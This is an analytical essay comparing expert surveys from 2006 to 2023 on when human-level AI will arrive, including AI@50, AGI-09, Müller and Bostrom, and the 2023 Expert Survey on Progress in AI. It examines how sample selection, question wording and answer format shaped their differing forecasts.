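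The chart gives rough years for the Turing test. Nine people expected a machine to pass within about twenty years, so the 6th answer is no later than about 2030. Nader Elhefnawy, a blogger who also read the chart published by Goertzel and colleagues, counted 15 people who expected a pass by the 2040s, so the 16th answer must be 2050 or later, or "never". The 97 per cent interval therefore starts in about 2030 or earlier and ends after 2049. The narrower interval from the 7th to the 15th answer ends no later than the 2040s, but it would contain M only about 92 per cent of the time.

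The interval reflects uncertainty about the median opinion of AGI researchers, estimated from the answers of 21 of them, whereas the 2020 and 2075 dates given earlier reflect a typical participant's own uncertainty about when AI would pass the Turing test.

The median of 2045 for superhuman intelligence is even less reliable. Elhefnawy counted 11 people who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never", which leaves one of the 21 in between. If "never" counts as the latest possible answer, the median is the 11th answer, which is the latest of those by the 2040s. If one of those 11 people had said "never", the median would have been 2050 or later, and if two had, it would have been "never". The 97 per cent interval has no upper limit, because it ends at the 16th answer, which is "never". If the median instead leaves out the "never" answers, it covers only 12 people, all of whom believed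 that superhuman AI would come.

All 21 participants gave some milestones at least a 10 per cent chance of being reached within a few decades. Their agreement doesn't show that all AGI researchers agreed. If 13 per cent of AGI researchers disagreed, a random sample of 21 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled a larger sample at another AGI conference two years later. Sixty people replied, and the results were fairly similar, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. That makes it less likely that the 2009 dates were a fluke of the small sample, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, because the respondents again came from an AGI conference.

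### Did the results agree with AI@50?

These counts also let us test the claim by Goertzel and colleagues that their results "concur" with those of AI@50. The superhuman milestone is probably the best match for the Dartmouth question about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, since a machine might pass a school exam or hold a conversation and still lack much of human intelligence. The AGI-09 column uses Elhefnawy's counts.

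| Answer | AI@50: simulate every aspect of human intelligence | AGI-09: superhuman intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-century (2056 for AI@50, the 2040s for AGI-09) | 23 of 123 (19%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Later | 50 of 123 (41%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Never | 50 of 123 (41%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

The share who expected success by mid-century was almost three times as high at AGI-09 as at AI@50, even though the AGI-09 participants had a slightly earlier cut-off and arguably a harder milestone. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if only 19 per cent of AGI researchers had held this view, a random sample of 21 would include 11 or more who did only about once in 2,000 tries. The gap is wider still for the Turing test, which 15 of the 21 expected a machine to pass by the 2040s.

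The proportions answering "never" were much closer, at 41 and 43 per cent. This may be the best evidence for the paper's claim, although the paper doesn't mention it. Among those who thought the machines would come at all, 11 of 12 at AGI-09 expected them by mid-century, compared with 23 of 73 at Dartmouth. On these figures, the two groups disagreed mainly about when the machines would come.

That similarity is unreliable, because nine out of 21 is compatible with a true share from about a fifth to two thirds. The questions also differ. A person might believe that machines will match humans but never surpass them, or that they will far surpass humans in science without ever simulating human emotions.

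Goertzel and colleagues also concluded that the possibility of "human-level AGI just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. The AGI-09 survey could not establish this, because even a fringe belief in imminent AGI would probably be common at a conference of people trying to build it. The views of other researchers are better evidence, and at AI@50 only nine of 123 voters had chosen a date within 25 years.

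## What did the other small surveys of 2007 to 2012 find?

In January 2011, as the full AGI-09 study came out, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on machine intelligence called Winter Intelligence. Bostrom, who directed the institute, and Sandberg, who worked there, polled the participants on 16 January. Theirs is the best documented of four small surveys from these years. The others are a two-question poll after the AGI-11 conference, a series of email interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel, and Klein's online poll of 2007.

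### The Winter Intelligence survey

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a much higher standard than passing the Turing test. Participants gave the dates by which they thought such a machine had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, and they could write "never" instead of a year. Thirty-five people returned the anonymous form, a response rate of about 41 per cent.

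| Chance that the machine exists | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest year given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The middle half of the answers, between the two quartiles, fits into one decade for the 10 per cent date and covers 150 years for the 90 per cent date.

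The table leaves out five people who doubted that such a machine would ever come. Two implied that it was impossible, and the other three put the chance of it ever arriving above 50 per cent but below 90. Muehlhauser confirms in an article for MIRI that the medians come from the remaining 30 answers.

Leaving out the five doubters probably made the medians earlier, but only by a limited amount. With all 35 people included, the median would be the 18th-earliest answer. Even if all five doubters counted as later than everyone else, that answer would come from one of the other 30 and fall before their upper quartile, which is roughly their 23rd answer. The median could therefore be no later than 2080 for the 50 per cent date and 2250 for the 90 per cent date.

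Six respondents worked in philosophy, eight in AI and robotics, and eight in computer science and engineering, while the rest came from fields ranging from neuroscience to literature and business. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between these groups in their views on who would build the machine, how it would resemble a brain, or what would follow. They concluded that respondents' views "did not link strongly to their formal background".

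That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the groups were tiny. With six philosophers and eight AI researchers, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' true averages are more than one and a half standard deviations apart, which is nearly as large as the gap between the average heights of men and women. Sandberg and Bostrom also don't include the dates in their list of answers that showed no difference. Sandberg made a broader claim in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), writing that there were "no real group differences" between philosophers, AI people and other academics. The survey doesn't show that AI researchers and philosophers expected different dates, but it could easily have missed a difference of ten or twenty years.

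### Very good, very bad, or both

Participants also divided 100 per cent among five possible results of human-level and more advanced machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The totals peaked at both extremes.

Many individual participants gave a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern mostly did not come from a split between enthusiasts and alarmists. To illustrate with invented figures, a typical participant might have put 35 per cent on the best outcome, 35 per cent on the worst and little in between. One participant added that the two extremes could even occur together, since enormous benefits could come with an extraordinary need for control.

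People who gave later 10 per cent dates were more likely to expect neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. Sandberg and Bostrom had compared more than a hundred pairs of answers, so they used a stricter significance threshold to allow for chance correlations, and this one still met it. However, a few extreme answers can produce a high correlation in such a small sample. Three quarters of the 10 per cent dates were 2030 or earlier and the latest was 2080, so one or two late dates from people who expected neutral consequences might account for much of the correlation.

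The participants disagreed about how human-level AI would be built. Of the 32 who answered, eight thought it would most likely copy biology very closely, as in whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain. Twelve expected a design inspired by the brain, and twelve a completely artificial one. If all three views were equally common among such people, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60 per cent of the time. Most expected the first such machine to come from industry, academia or the military, and thought small groups and open-source projects were less likely to build it.

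Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machines within five years. Some chose animals, including a rat, a crow, a dog and monkeys. Others wanted an AI that could win an Oxford Union-style debate, or one that could do AI research as well as a person. One respondent wrote that the milestone had already passed, since otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion. Another thought that the intelligence of a child of seven or eight would be enough. At AGI-09, the median date for an AI that could do a slightly older child's schoolwork was fifteen years before the median for superhuman intelligence.

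### The question about Watson

One question asked how likely Watson, a computer IBM had built to play Jeopardy!, was to beat the programme's greatest human champions in a match only weeks away, on 14–16 February 2011. Jeopardy! is an American television quiz that depends on puns and general knowledge. The median participant gave Watson, which went on to win, a 64.5 per cent chance. The mean was about 60 per cent, and answers ranged from 30 to 90 per cent.

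Sandberg and Bostrom call the participants "only mildly confident". On a five-point scale of how much they had thought about these issues before the conference, the participants averaged 3.75, close to the level labelled "minor research focus / sustained study". IBM had not kept Watson entirely hidden before the real match. One respondent confused a practice match with it and believed that Watson had already won.

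A single result can't show that 64.5 per cent was a bad estimate, because events to which a good forecaster gives that probability should fail to happen about a third of the time. Still, most respondents thought the actual outcome more likely than not, and their answers to this question are no evidence that they were wildly overconfident about machines. Philosophers had the lowest median, 50 per cent, and the mixed group of other academics and business people had the highest, 70 per cent, so the AI specialists' median lay between them. The differences were not statistically significant. The answers to this question are a poor guide to the others on the form, since judging a finished machine a month before a quiz has little in common with predicting the date of an invention that nobody knew how to make.

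The paper describes an informal poll of a self-selected group, in which visiting groups probably held "correlated views", and advises readers to treat the results with great caution. Its main conclusion is that participants saw a substantial chance of human-level machine intelligence around the middle of the century. It also reports that they were somewhat more pessimistic than the respondents at AGI-09, especially in their 90 per cent dates.

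### The AGI-11 poll

Barrat and Goertzel's poll of the AGI-11 conference later in 2011 was much simpler. They emailed the participants two questions afterwards. Sixty of the more than 200 people who had registered replied, a response rate below 30 per cent.

According to AI Impacts, they first asked when AGI would be "effectively implemented", and left each respondent to decide what counted as AGI. Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, gives the results as 42 per cent before 2030, 25 per cent between 2030 and 2049, 20 per cent in the second half of the century, 10 per cent after 2100 and 2 per cent never. For sixty people, that means 25, 15, 12, 6 and 1, which add up to 59. Nobody skipped the question, so somebody probably misrounded or miscopied a figure. The median falls between 2030 and 2049 whichever answer the missing person gave.

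The open definition is a bigger problem. One respondent could have had in mind a program that holds a decent conversation, and another a machine that does everything people do, so the sixty respondents may have given dates for quite a few different inventions.

About 85 per cent agreed with the second statement, that AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind". Respondents could answer only true or false, so the result doesn't distinguish people who had no worries from those who thought a wonderful outcome slightly more likely than a catastrophe, a view that was common at the Oxford conference. Many respondents complained about the survey's structure in their comments and suggested more or different options.

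### Kruel's email interviews

Kruel, who wrote under the name XiXiDu, chose his experts one at a time. From 2011 he emailed questions to researchers and published the replies, most of them on LessWrong, a community blog where AI risk was a regular topic. *Interview series on risks from AI*, the blog's index of the replies, includes the email he sent and names the people who answered, among them Nilsson, Schmidhuber, the AI researcher Pat Hayes and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

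Kruel asked respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He told them to assume favourable political and economic development and no global catastrophe. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a comparison of such polls, points out that machines might reach this standard before they are fully human-level. For example, a machine that was brilliant at programming but had no social skills would meet Kruel's standard but not the Oxford one.

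The median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070, and 2035 was the earliest 50 per cent date of any survey from this period. Muehlhauser, who kept the spreadsheet, counted 33 experts by May 2013, leaving out a 34th interviewee, the historian Richard Carrier. Of the 33, 19 gave all three dates. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives the same medians but lists 37 interviewees and 20 full answers. The index lists 36 names. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series from 2011 to 2013, so the counts may differ because they were made at different times.

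The experts who gave no full set of dates matter more than these small discrepancies. Muehlhauser counted 14 of them. The median of 19 answers is the 10th earliest, but the median of 33 would be the 17th. If all 14 privately expected later dates than the rest, the whole group's median would be the third-latest of the 19 answers, which could be far beyond 2035. We cannot know what they expected, but some of them may have thought that the question had no sensible numerical answer. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, objected to talk of "probability" when Kruel asked him about human extinction.

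The invitation may also have put off sceptics, because its subject line was "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence" and it listed the people who had already replied. Some sceptics replied anyway. Hayes put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Most of the others also seem to have found it implausible, according to AI Impacts. Kruel's respondents gave earlier dates than the Oxford participants and worried much less about disaster, although the questions about harm differed between the two surveys.

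### Klein's online poll

Klein's online survey of August 2007 was the largest, earliest and least controlled. Klein asked, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports 888 responses from "friends" of an unspecified kind, about half of whom gave a date before 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom place the median between 2030 and 2050 and describe the respondents as mostly AI optimists.

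Nobody knows which population Klein's friends represent, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. In a random sample of 888 people, it would normally be three or four percentage points for a share of about half. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a later discussion of AI forecasts, guesses that many of the friends were not AI experts. Klein asked about AI surpassing people, which should take at least as long as matching them, yet the answers were close to those in the other surveys.

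### Do the surveys confirm one another?

| Survey | Answers behind the result | What would arrive | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | not asked | median answer 2030–2050 | not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | 30 of 35 | A substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
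| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 | AGI, as each respondent defined it | not asked | median answer 2030–2049 | not asked |
| Kruel, from 2011 | 19 of 33 | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

Every central date falls between 2030 and 2050. The five groups of experts were not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be.

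Three of the surveys are connected through Goertzel. He helped run the polls at AGI-09 and AGI-11, and Dambrot's (2011) article about him lists him as chair of the AGI conference series, chief executive of Novamente and an adviser to the Singularity Institute. Klein had worked for both Novamente and the Singularity Institute by the time he ran his poll. The Singularity Institute later became MIRI, where Muehlhauser compiled Kruel's results. Kruel's interviewees included Schmidhuber, who had given a keynote at AGI-09, and J. Storrs Hall, who spoke at AGI-11 according to the conference programme. Of the 27 interviewees whose predictions were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classes 10 as AGI researchers.

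It is unknown how many people, if any, answered more than one survey, because the Oxford forms were anonymous and Klein's friends are unidentified. But the groups could have had the same bias even with no members in common. People who read the same books, attend the same talks and choose a field because they expect it to succeed soon will tend to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n people give estimates with equally variable errors, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. The four surveys other than Klein's had 135 respondents, counting only the 19 full answers to Kruel. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but as an illustration, a correlation of just 0.1 would make their average about as accurate as that of nine independent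 people (135 / 14.4). Adding all 888 of Klein's friends would raise this to 9.9, and no number of further respondents could raise it above ten.

In his blog post, Sandberg observed that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* attributes most of the agreement to the fact that "people talk to each other and hear about similar famous predictions". It still counts the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different results would have shown that at least some of the surveys were badly wrong. That is fair, but avoiding wildly different results is only a minimal test of accuracy.

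A survey of people slightly outside these circles gave a much later date. In 2005 William Bainbridge published the answers of 26 contributors to conferences on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Few of them worked in AI. Their median estimate of when humanity would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085. Muehlhauser thought even this group contained too many enthusiasts.

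## Why did the polls give such different answers?

The AI@50 and AGI-09 polls differed in their questions, respondents and answer formats. Any of these differences could have shifted the predicted dates. Later surveys varied one thing at a time, so they give a rough idea of how much each can matter.

The gap between the polls is wider than the 16 years between 2040, the AGI-09 median for the Turing test, and 2056, when the Dartmouth answer "more than 50 years" begins. Only 23 of the 123 Dartmouth voters chose a date up to 2056, and 50 chose "more than 50 years". The median vote was the 62nd, so if those 50 people were ordered by the dates they had in mind, the median voter would be 39th, later than about three quarters of them. Nobody recorded those dates, but the median could well have been in the 22nd century.

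The three years between the polls probably explain very little of the difference. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which collects 65 public predictions of human-level AI, there is almost no correlation (0.13) between the year of a prediction and how many years away it put human-level AI. People who always expected it to be the same number of years away would have given slightly later dates in 2009 than in 2006, not earlier ones.

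### One question for four groups

The best evidence on how the choice of respondents affected the answers comes from Müller and Bostrom, who put the same question to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the questionnaire with one school of thought.

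| Group | Answered | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

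The philosophy conference participants were mostly theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The Greek association admits only published researchers, and the most-cited authors were older and more senior than the average academic. Despite these differences, the three groups gave almost the same 50 per cent date, while the AGI group's was eight to ten years earlier. All four groups put the 10 per cent date between 2020 and 2024, so the AGI group thought an early arrival about as likely as the other groups did.

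The combined median of 2040 obscures this difference because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. AI Impacts' table of surveys also obscures it by wrongly listing 2040 as the year by which the most-cited authors gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance. That figure was apparently copied from the row for all respondents.

Ten years is not enough to explain the Dartmouth result. At least half of the most-cited authors who named a year gave a 50 per cent date of 2050 or earlier. If the AI@50 audience had held the same views and chosen the range that contained their 50 per cent date, about half would have chosen a date up to 2056, but only 19 per cent did.

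However, 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and sceptics may have been less willing to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and emailed them personally to press for a reply. Three answered. Two were from the most-cited group and expected human-level AI earlier than that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date for a 50 per cent chance of it that was 55 years later than the conference group's median.

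Müller and Bostrom pressed non-respondents for answers and found no sign that they leaned towards later dates, though they admit that the three people who replied can't settle the question. A larger check would still have missed anyone who refused even under pressure. If the 39 participants who didn't reply in the AGI group had all expected later dates than everyone else, the group's median would still have been one of the 72 answers received. Too few of the most-cited authors replied to limit their median in this way, so the true difference between the communities could be much larger than ten years.

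### What researchers said in public

AGI researchers and other AI researchers also differ in their public predictions. AI Impacts sorted its collection of predictions by the speaker's field and worked out, for each one, the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the most pessimistic.

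These figures come from very few people. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) includes a breakdown by Stuart Armstrong, who had studied an earlier version of the collection and calls the data "incredibly sparse". In his breakdown, 54 per cent of AGI researchers predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. These percentages are consistent with 7 people out of 13 and 6 out of 22. If the two groups held the same views, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

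People who volunteer a prediction may also hold more exciting views than people who fill in a form. AI Impacts estimates that about half of the surveys it checked gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. It counts AI@50 among the surveys that matched such statements, with a median of 2056 against 2051 to 2062. But the poll's "more than 50 years" option began in 2056, so the real median was later and the match is doubtful.

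AI Impacts offers two explanations for why AGI researchers expect earlier dates. They may know more, since they work on the problem itself, or the field may attract optimists. The second could be true even if nobody reasons badly. If people's estimates scatter at random around the right date and only those with early estimates join the field, its members will be too optimistic as a group. AI Impacts adds that people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take.

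The Dartmouth votes show how strongly this kind of selection could affect a poll's results. Suppose that AGI conferences attracted only the most optimistic fifth of AI researchers, and that the AI@50 audience was representative of AI researchers as a whole. The AGI group would then correspond to the 23 people who chose a date up to 2056. The median of those 23 is the 12th answer. Since nine people chose dates within 25 years, the 12th answer falls in the range from 26 to 50 years, or roughly 2032 to 2056. The AGI-09 median of 2040 is within that range.

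Selection could therefore explain the whole gap, even if wording and format had no effect. But the people polled at AGI-09 cannot all have come from the most optimistic fifth of the field, because nine of the 21 thought that machines would never become superhuman.

### How much could the students matter?

In his article for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave less weight to the AI@50 result because many of the voters were college students. Whether that matters depends partly on whether outsiders and researchers predict different dates. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that the two groups did not. But Grace found that they had misread a column in their own spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they had taken it to record whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

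When AI Impacts sorted predictors into groups, those who were neither AI researchers nor futurists had a median prediction of 2101, fifty years later than the AI researchers' median. This group had only six people, none chosen to represent students, but its later median makes it plausible that students pushed the AI@50 result towards scepticism.

Even so, the students can't have changed the result much. Moor's "several dozen" graduate and postdoctoral students might mean 36 voters. Even if all 36 were among the 100 people who answered "more than 50 years" or "never", 64 of the other 87 voters (74 per cent) gave one of those two answers, compared with 81 per cent of all voters. The other voters would have split evenly only if 77 students had voted and all of them had given one of those answers. Dartmouth College's programme mentions just one undergraduate, who helped to prepare an exhibition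 in the library.

The students could also have made the result more optimistic. If the 36 students included all 23 people who chose a date within fifty years, the remaining 87 voters were all sceptics. Young people who have just entered a field are not obviously more pessimistic about it than their professors.

### Simulating intelligence and understanding the brain

The three published questions from AI@50 show the effect of wording better than any comparison between conferences, because the same audience answered them on the same day. Only 19 per cent expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years. Nearly half expected people to understand the brain's mental steps well enough by then to simulate human thought, and nearly half expected the same of its architecture.

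The published totals don't track individual voters, but if all 110 people who voted on the architecture were among the 123 who had voted on simulation, many must have changed their answers. Fifty people had said "never" about simulation. At most 13 of them (123 − 110) can have skipped the architecture question, and at most 15 can have said "never" again, so at least 22 must have given a date.

The minimum depends on this assumption because it falls by one for every person who voted on the architecture but not on simulation. The number of voters rose by 21 between the question on mental steps and the one on architecture. If those 21 had just arrived and so hadn't voted on simulation, the minimum is one person. More likely, most of them had voted on simulation and skipped the question on mental steps, but the totals don't prove it.

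Fifty-one voters expected enough understanding of the architecture within fifty years, but only 23 expected simulation by then. On the same assumption, at least 28 people therefore expected the understanding within that time but doubted that simulation would come.

These people may have been consistent. Someone could expect neuroscientists to finish their work in 2050 and engineers to need another thirty years, or think that machines will reproduce human thought but not everything else that counts as intelligence. The brain questions mentioned only "human thought", while the simulation question covered learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", which could lead people to look for the hardest part. Trenchard More, for example, had doubts about imagination.

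Requiring machines to match every aspect of intelligence also lowers the probability of success, even for an optimist. Suppose someone divides intelligence into ten abilities and gives machines a 90 per cent chance of mastering each one by 2056. If the ten are independent, the chance of mastering all of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Progress on one ability would probably help with others, so the figure should be higher, but it can't exceed the chance for the hardest ability. The Turing test, which the AGI-09 survey asked about, required only one performance, though a demanding one.

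The Dartmouth question was also about "the earliest" that machines would succeed, which should have led voters to choose earlier dates. If they noticed that word, the audience was even more sceptical than it appears from the percentages.

### Did "never" mean that machines can't be conscious?

In the article for MIRI, Muehlhauser also suggested that some AI@50 voters took the question's phrase "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Many people have philosophical objections to the idea that a machine could be conscious, and they would answer "never" however clever they expected machines to become. He suspected that "never" would have been far less common if the question had been about AI replacing people in almost all jobs.

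Müller and Bostrom asked almost that question, and only 7 of their 170 respondents (4 per cent) ticked "never" beside the 50 per cent probability, compared with 41 per cent at Dartmouth. This supports Muehlhauser, but less strongly than it seems to. Sceptics who received the survey by email could ignore it, as Dreyfus wanted to, whereas at a conference they only had to press a button to answer. The answers also mean different things. To tick "never" beside 50 per cent, a respondent had to think it more likely than not that the machine would never exist. More people, 28 (16.5 per cent), ticked it beside 90 per cent, where a smaller doubt was enough.

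A voter who believed machines would never be conscious could also have consistently given a date at AI@50 instead of answering "never". The question was about simulating intelligence, and a simulation need not have every property of the original. But the audience had to choose from a few answers on a screen and couldn't explain their choices, so some people may have voted on their general feeling about thinking machines.

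Answers to the other questions partly support Muehlhauser. "Never" was much less common on the two brain questions, which suggests that something in the phrase "every aspect" led people to choose it. That may not have been consciousness, since human thought is conscious too. At AGI-09, 43 per cent said "never" about superhuman intelligence, which did not require machines to reproduce every aspect of the mind.

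If Muehlhauser was right about all 50 "never" votes, they can be left out, but 50 of the other 73 voters (68 per cent) still said "more than 50 years". If the 50 people who said "never" had given dates in the same proportions as everyone else, about 16 of them would have chosen a date up to 2056, raising the share of all voters who expected success by then from 19 to 32 per cent. To bring the median down to fifty years, 39 of the 50 would have had to choose such a date, and nothing suggests that people with a philosophical objection were so optimistic about technology.

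### Dates, probabilities and menus

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the largest test of how much the form of a question can change the answers from the same group of people. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports that participants were randomly assigned different versions of some questions. Because the assignment was random and the groups were large, a difference between the answers to two versions comes from the questions, not from who received them.

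One version asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each participant gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

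| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents in all three surveys expected machines to be able to do every task at least 69 years before they could do every occupation. Taken literally, these answers are in the wrong order. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* explains that Katja Grace meant "task" so broadly that an occupation is just a complicated task. Machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation, so the date for tasks should be the same or later.

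Grace and colleagues do not know why, but note that the two versions differed in more than one word. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated when machines would take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that machines would take over last. Somebody who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than somebody thinking about tasks in general. At AI@50, the phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" may also have led people to think of the hardest case.

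The survey also compared two ways of asking for a forecast. Half of the participants received a probability and named a number of years, and the other half named the probability for a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers gave a 50 per cent chance 17 years from 2023, in 2040, and the second group's gave it after 34 years, in 2057.

AGI-09 used the first of these forms, in which people name the years. AI@50 used neither, but its menu resembled the second, because it set boundaries at 10, 25 and 50 years and the audience had to answer within them. If the resemblance is close enough, the format alone could move the AGI-09 median past AI@50's 50-year boundary of 2056. The median was 2040, which was 31 years away. Doubling the wait gives 2071, and adding 17 years gives 2057. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has tested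 AGI researchers in this way, and the effect on AI authors in 2023 may have been larger or smaller than it would have been on anyone in 2009.

The economist Robin Hanson took a different approach, informally asking roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years. According to AI Impacts, about half said 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. But when Grace and colleagues asked their participants about past progress and extrapolated from the answers, the median projection for a field to reach human level was 19 years. Hanson's late dates may therefore be due more to his tiny sample than to his method.

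Some sceptics will give a date if a form asks for one. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, about 30 people ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, but only seven ticked "never" for the 50 per cent probability. At least 20 of those who ruled out every method must therefore have named a year for that probability or left the line blank. A few may have misunderstood the box, but more of them would probably have chosen "never" if it had been one of five equal options.

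### Etzioni's menu

A 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a very short list of answer choices can affect the results. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI, the main American AI association, sent one anonymous question that March to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. They were asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied.

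Of the 80 respondents, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose "more than 25 years" and 20 chose "never". Etzioni presented this in *MIT Technology Review* as a refutation of Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had used his survey with Müller. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw AI as a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54, and he was certainly worried about AI. Dafoe and Russell object that Etzioni's poll had no question about a threat, and that its dates agree with Bostrom's. They say that more than half of Bostrom's respondents also gave dates more than 25 years away, even for an even chance of merely human-level machines. This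 is correct, though only narrowly for the whole group, whose median of 2040 was 27 or 28 years ahead. They add that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

Their point about the dates is right, although "inevitable" overstates the answers of people who only picked a time range. In a short response printed below the article, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of his data but did not address how wide the last time range was.

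If we merge the Dartmouth categories to fit Etzioni's menu, the two polls look alike at the early end.

| Answer | AI@50, 2006: every aspect of human intelligence | AAAI Fellows, 2016: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 9 of 123 (7%) | 6 of 80 (8%) |
| More than 25 years | 64 of 123 (52%) | 54 of 80 (68%) |
| Never | 50 of 123 (41%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

In two polls taken ten years apart, almost the same small share of respondents from mainstream AI expected the achievement they were asked about within 25 years. Students can't have affected the second result, because every respondent was a Fellow. The Fellows were also less likely to say "never", although they were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. The difference could reflect AI's progress between the polls, but the Dartmouth phrase "every aspect" could also have led some people to answer "never"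 even though they were willing to believe in very clever machines.

### Separating the causes

Neither the students' votes nor votes based on an objection to conscious machines can explain the gap between AI@50 and AGI-09. If either group is excluded, even under the assumptions most damaging to the AI@50 poll, more than two thirds of its remaining respondents still expected human-level AI after 2056 or never.

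Differences in who was asked, how the questions were worded and which answers were offered could each explain why the polls disagreed. Selecting optimists strongly enough from a group with the AI@50 distribution of answers would produce the AGI-09 median. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved published AI researchers' answers by 69 years, and asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the predicted wait.

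Two polls are not enough to show how much each of these three causes contributed to the gap. AI@50 and AGI-09 differed in community, wording and format all at once, and they cover only two of the eight possible combinations. The causes may also interact. People who have spent years thinking about general intelligence may have a settled idea of what they are predicting, in which case a change in wording would affect their answers less than those of a computer vision specialist who has never considered the matter.

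Other surveys suggest that wording and format affect the answers more than the community polled. When asked the same question, AGI researchers gave dates about ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, while changes to the question shifted a single population's answers by 17 and 69 years. The effect of community is the least certain of the three, because 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not respond to the survey that found the ten-year difference.

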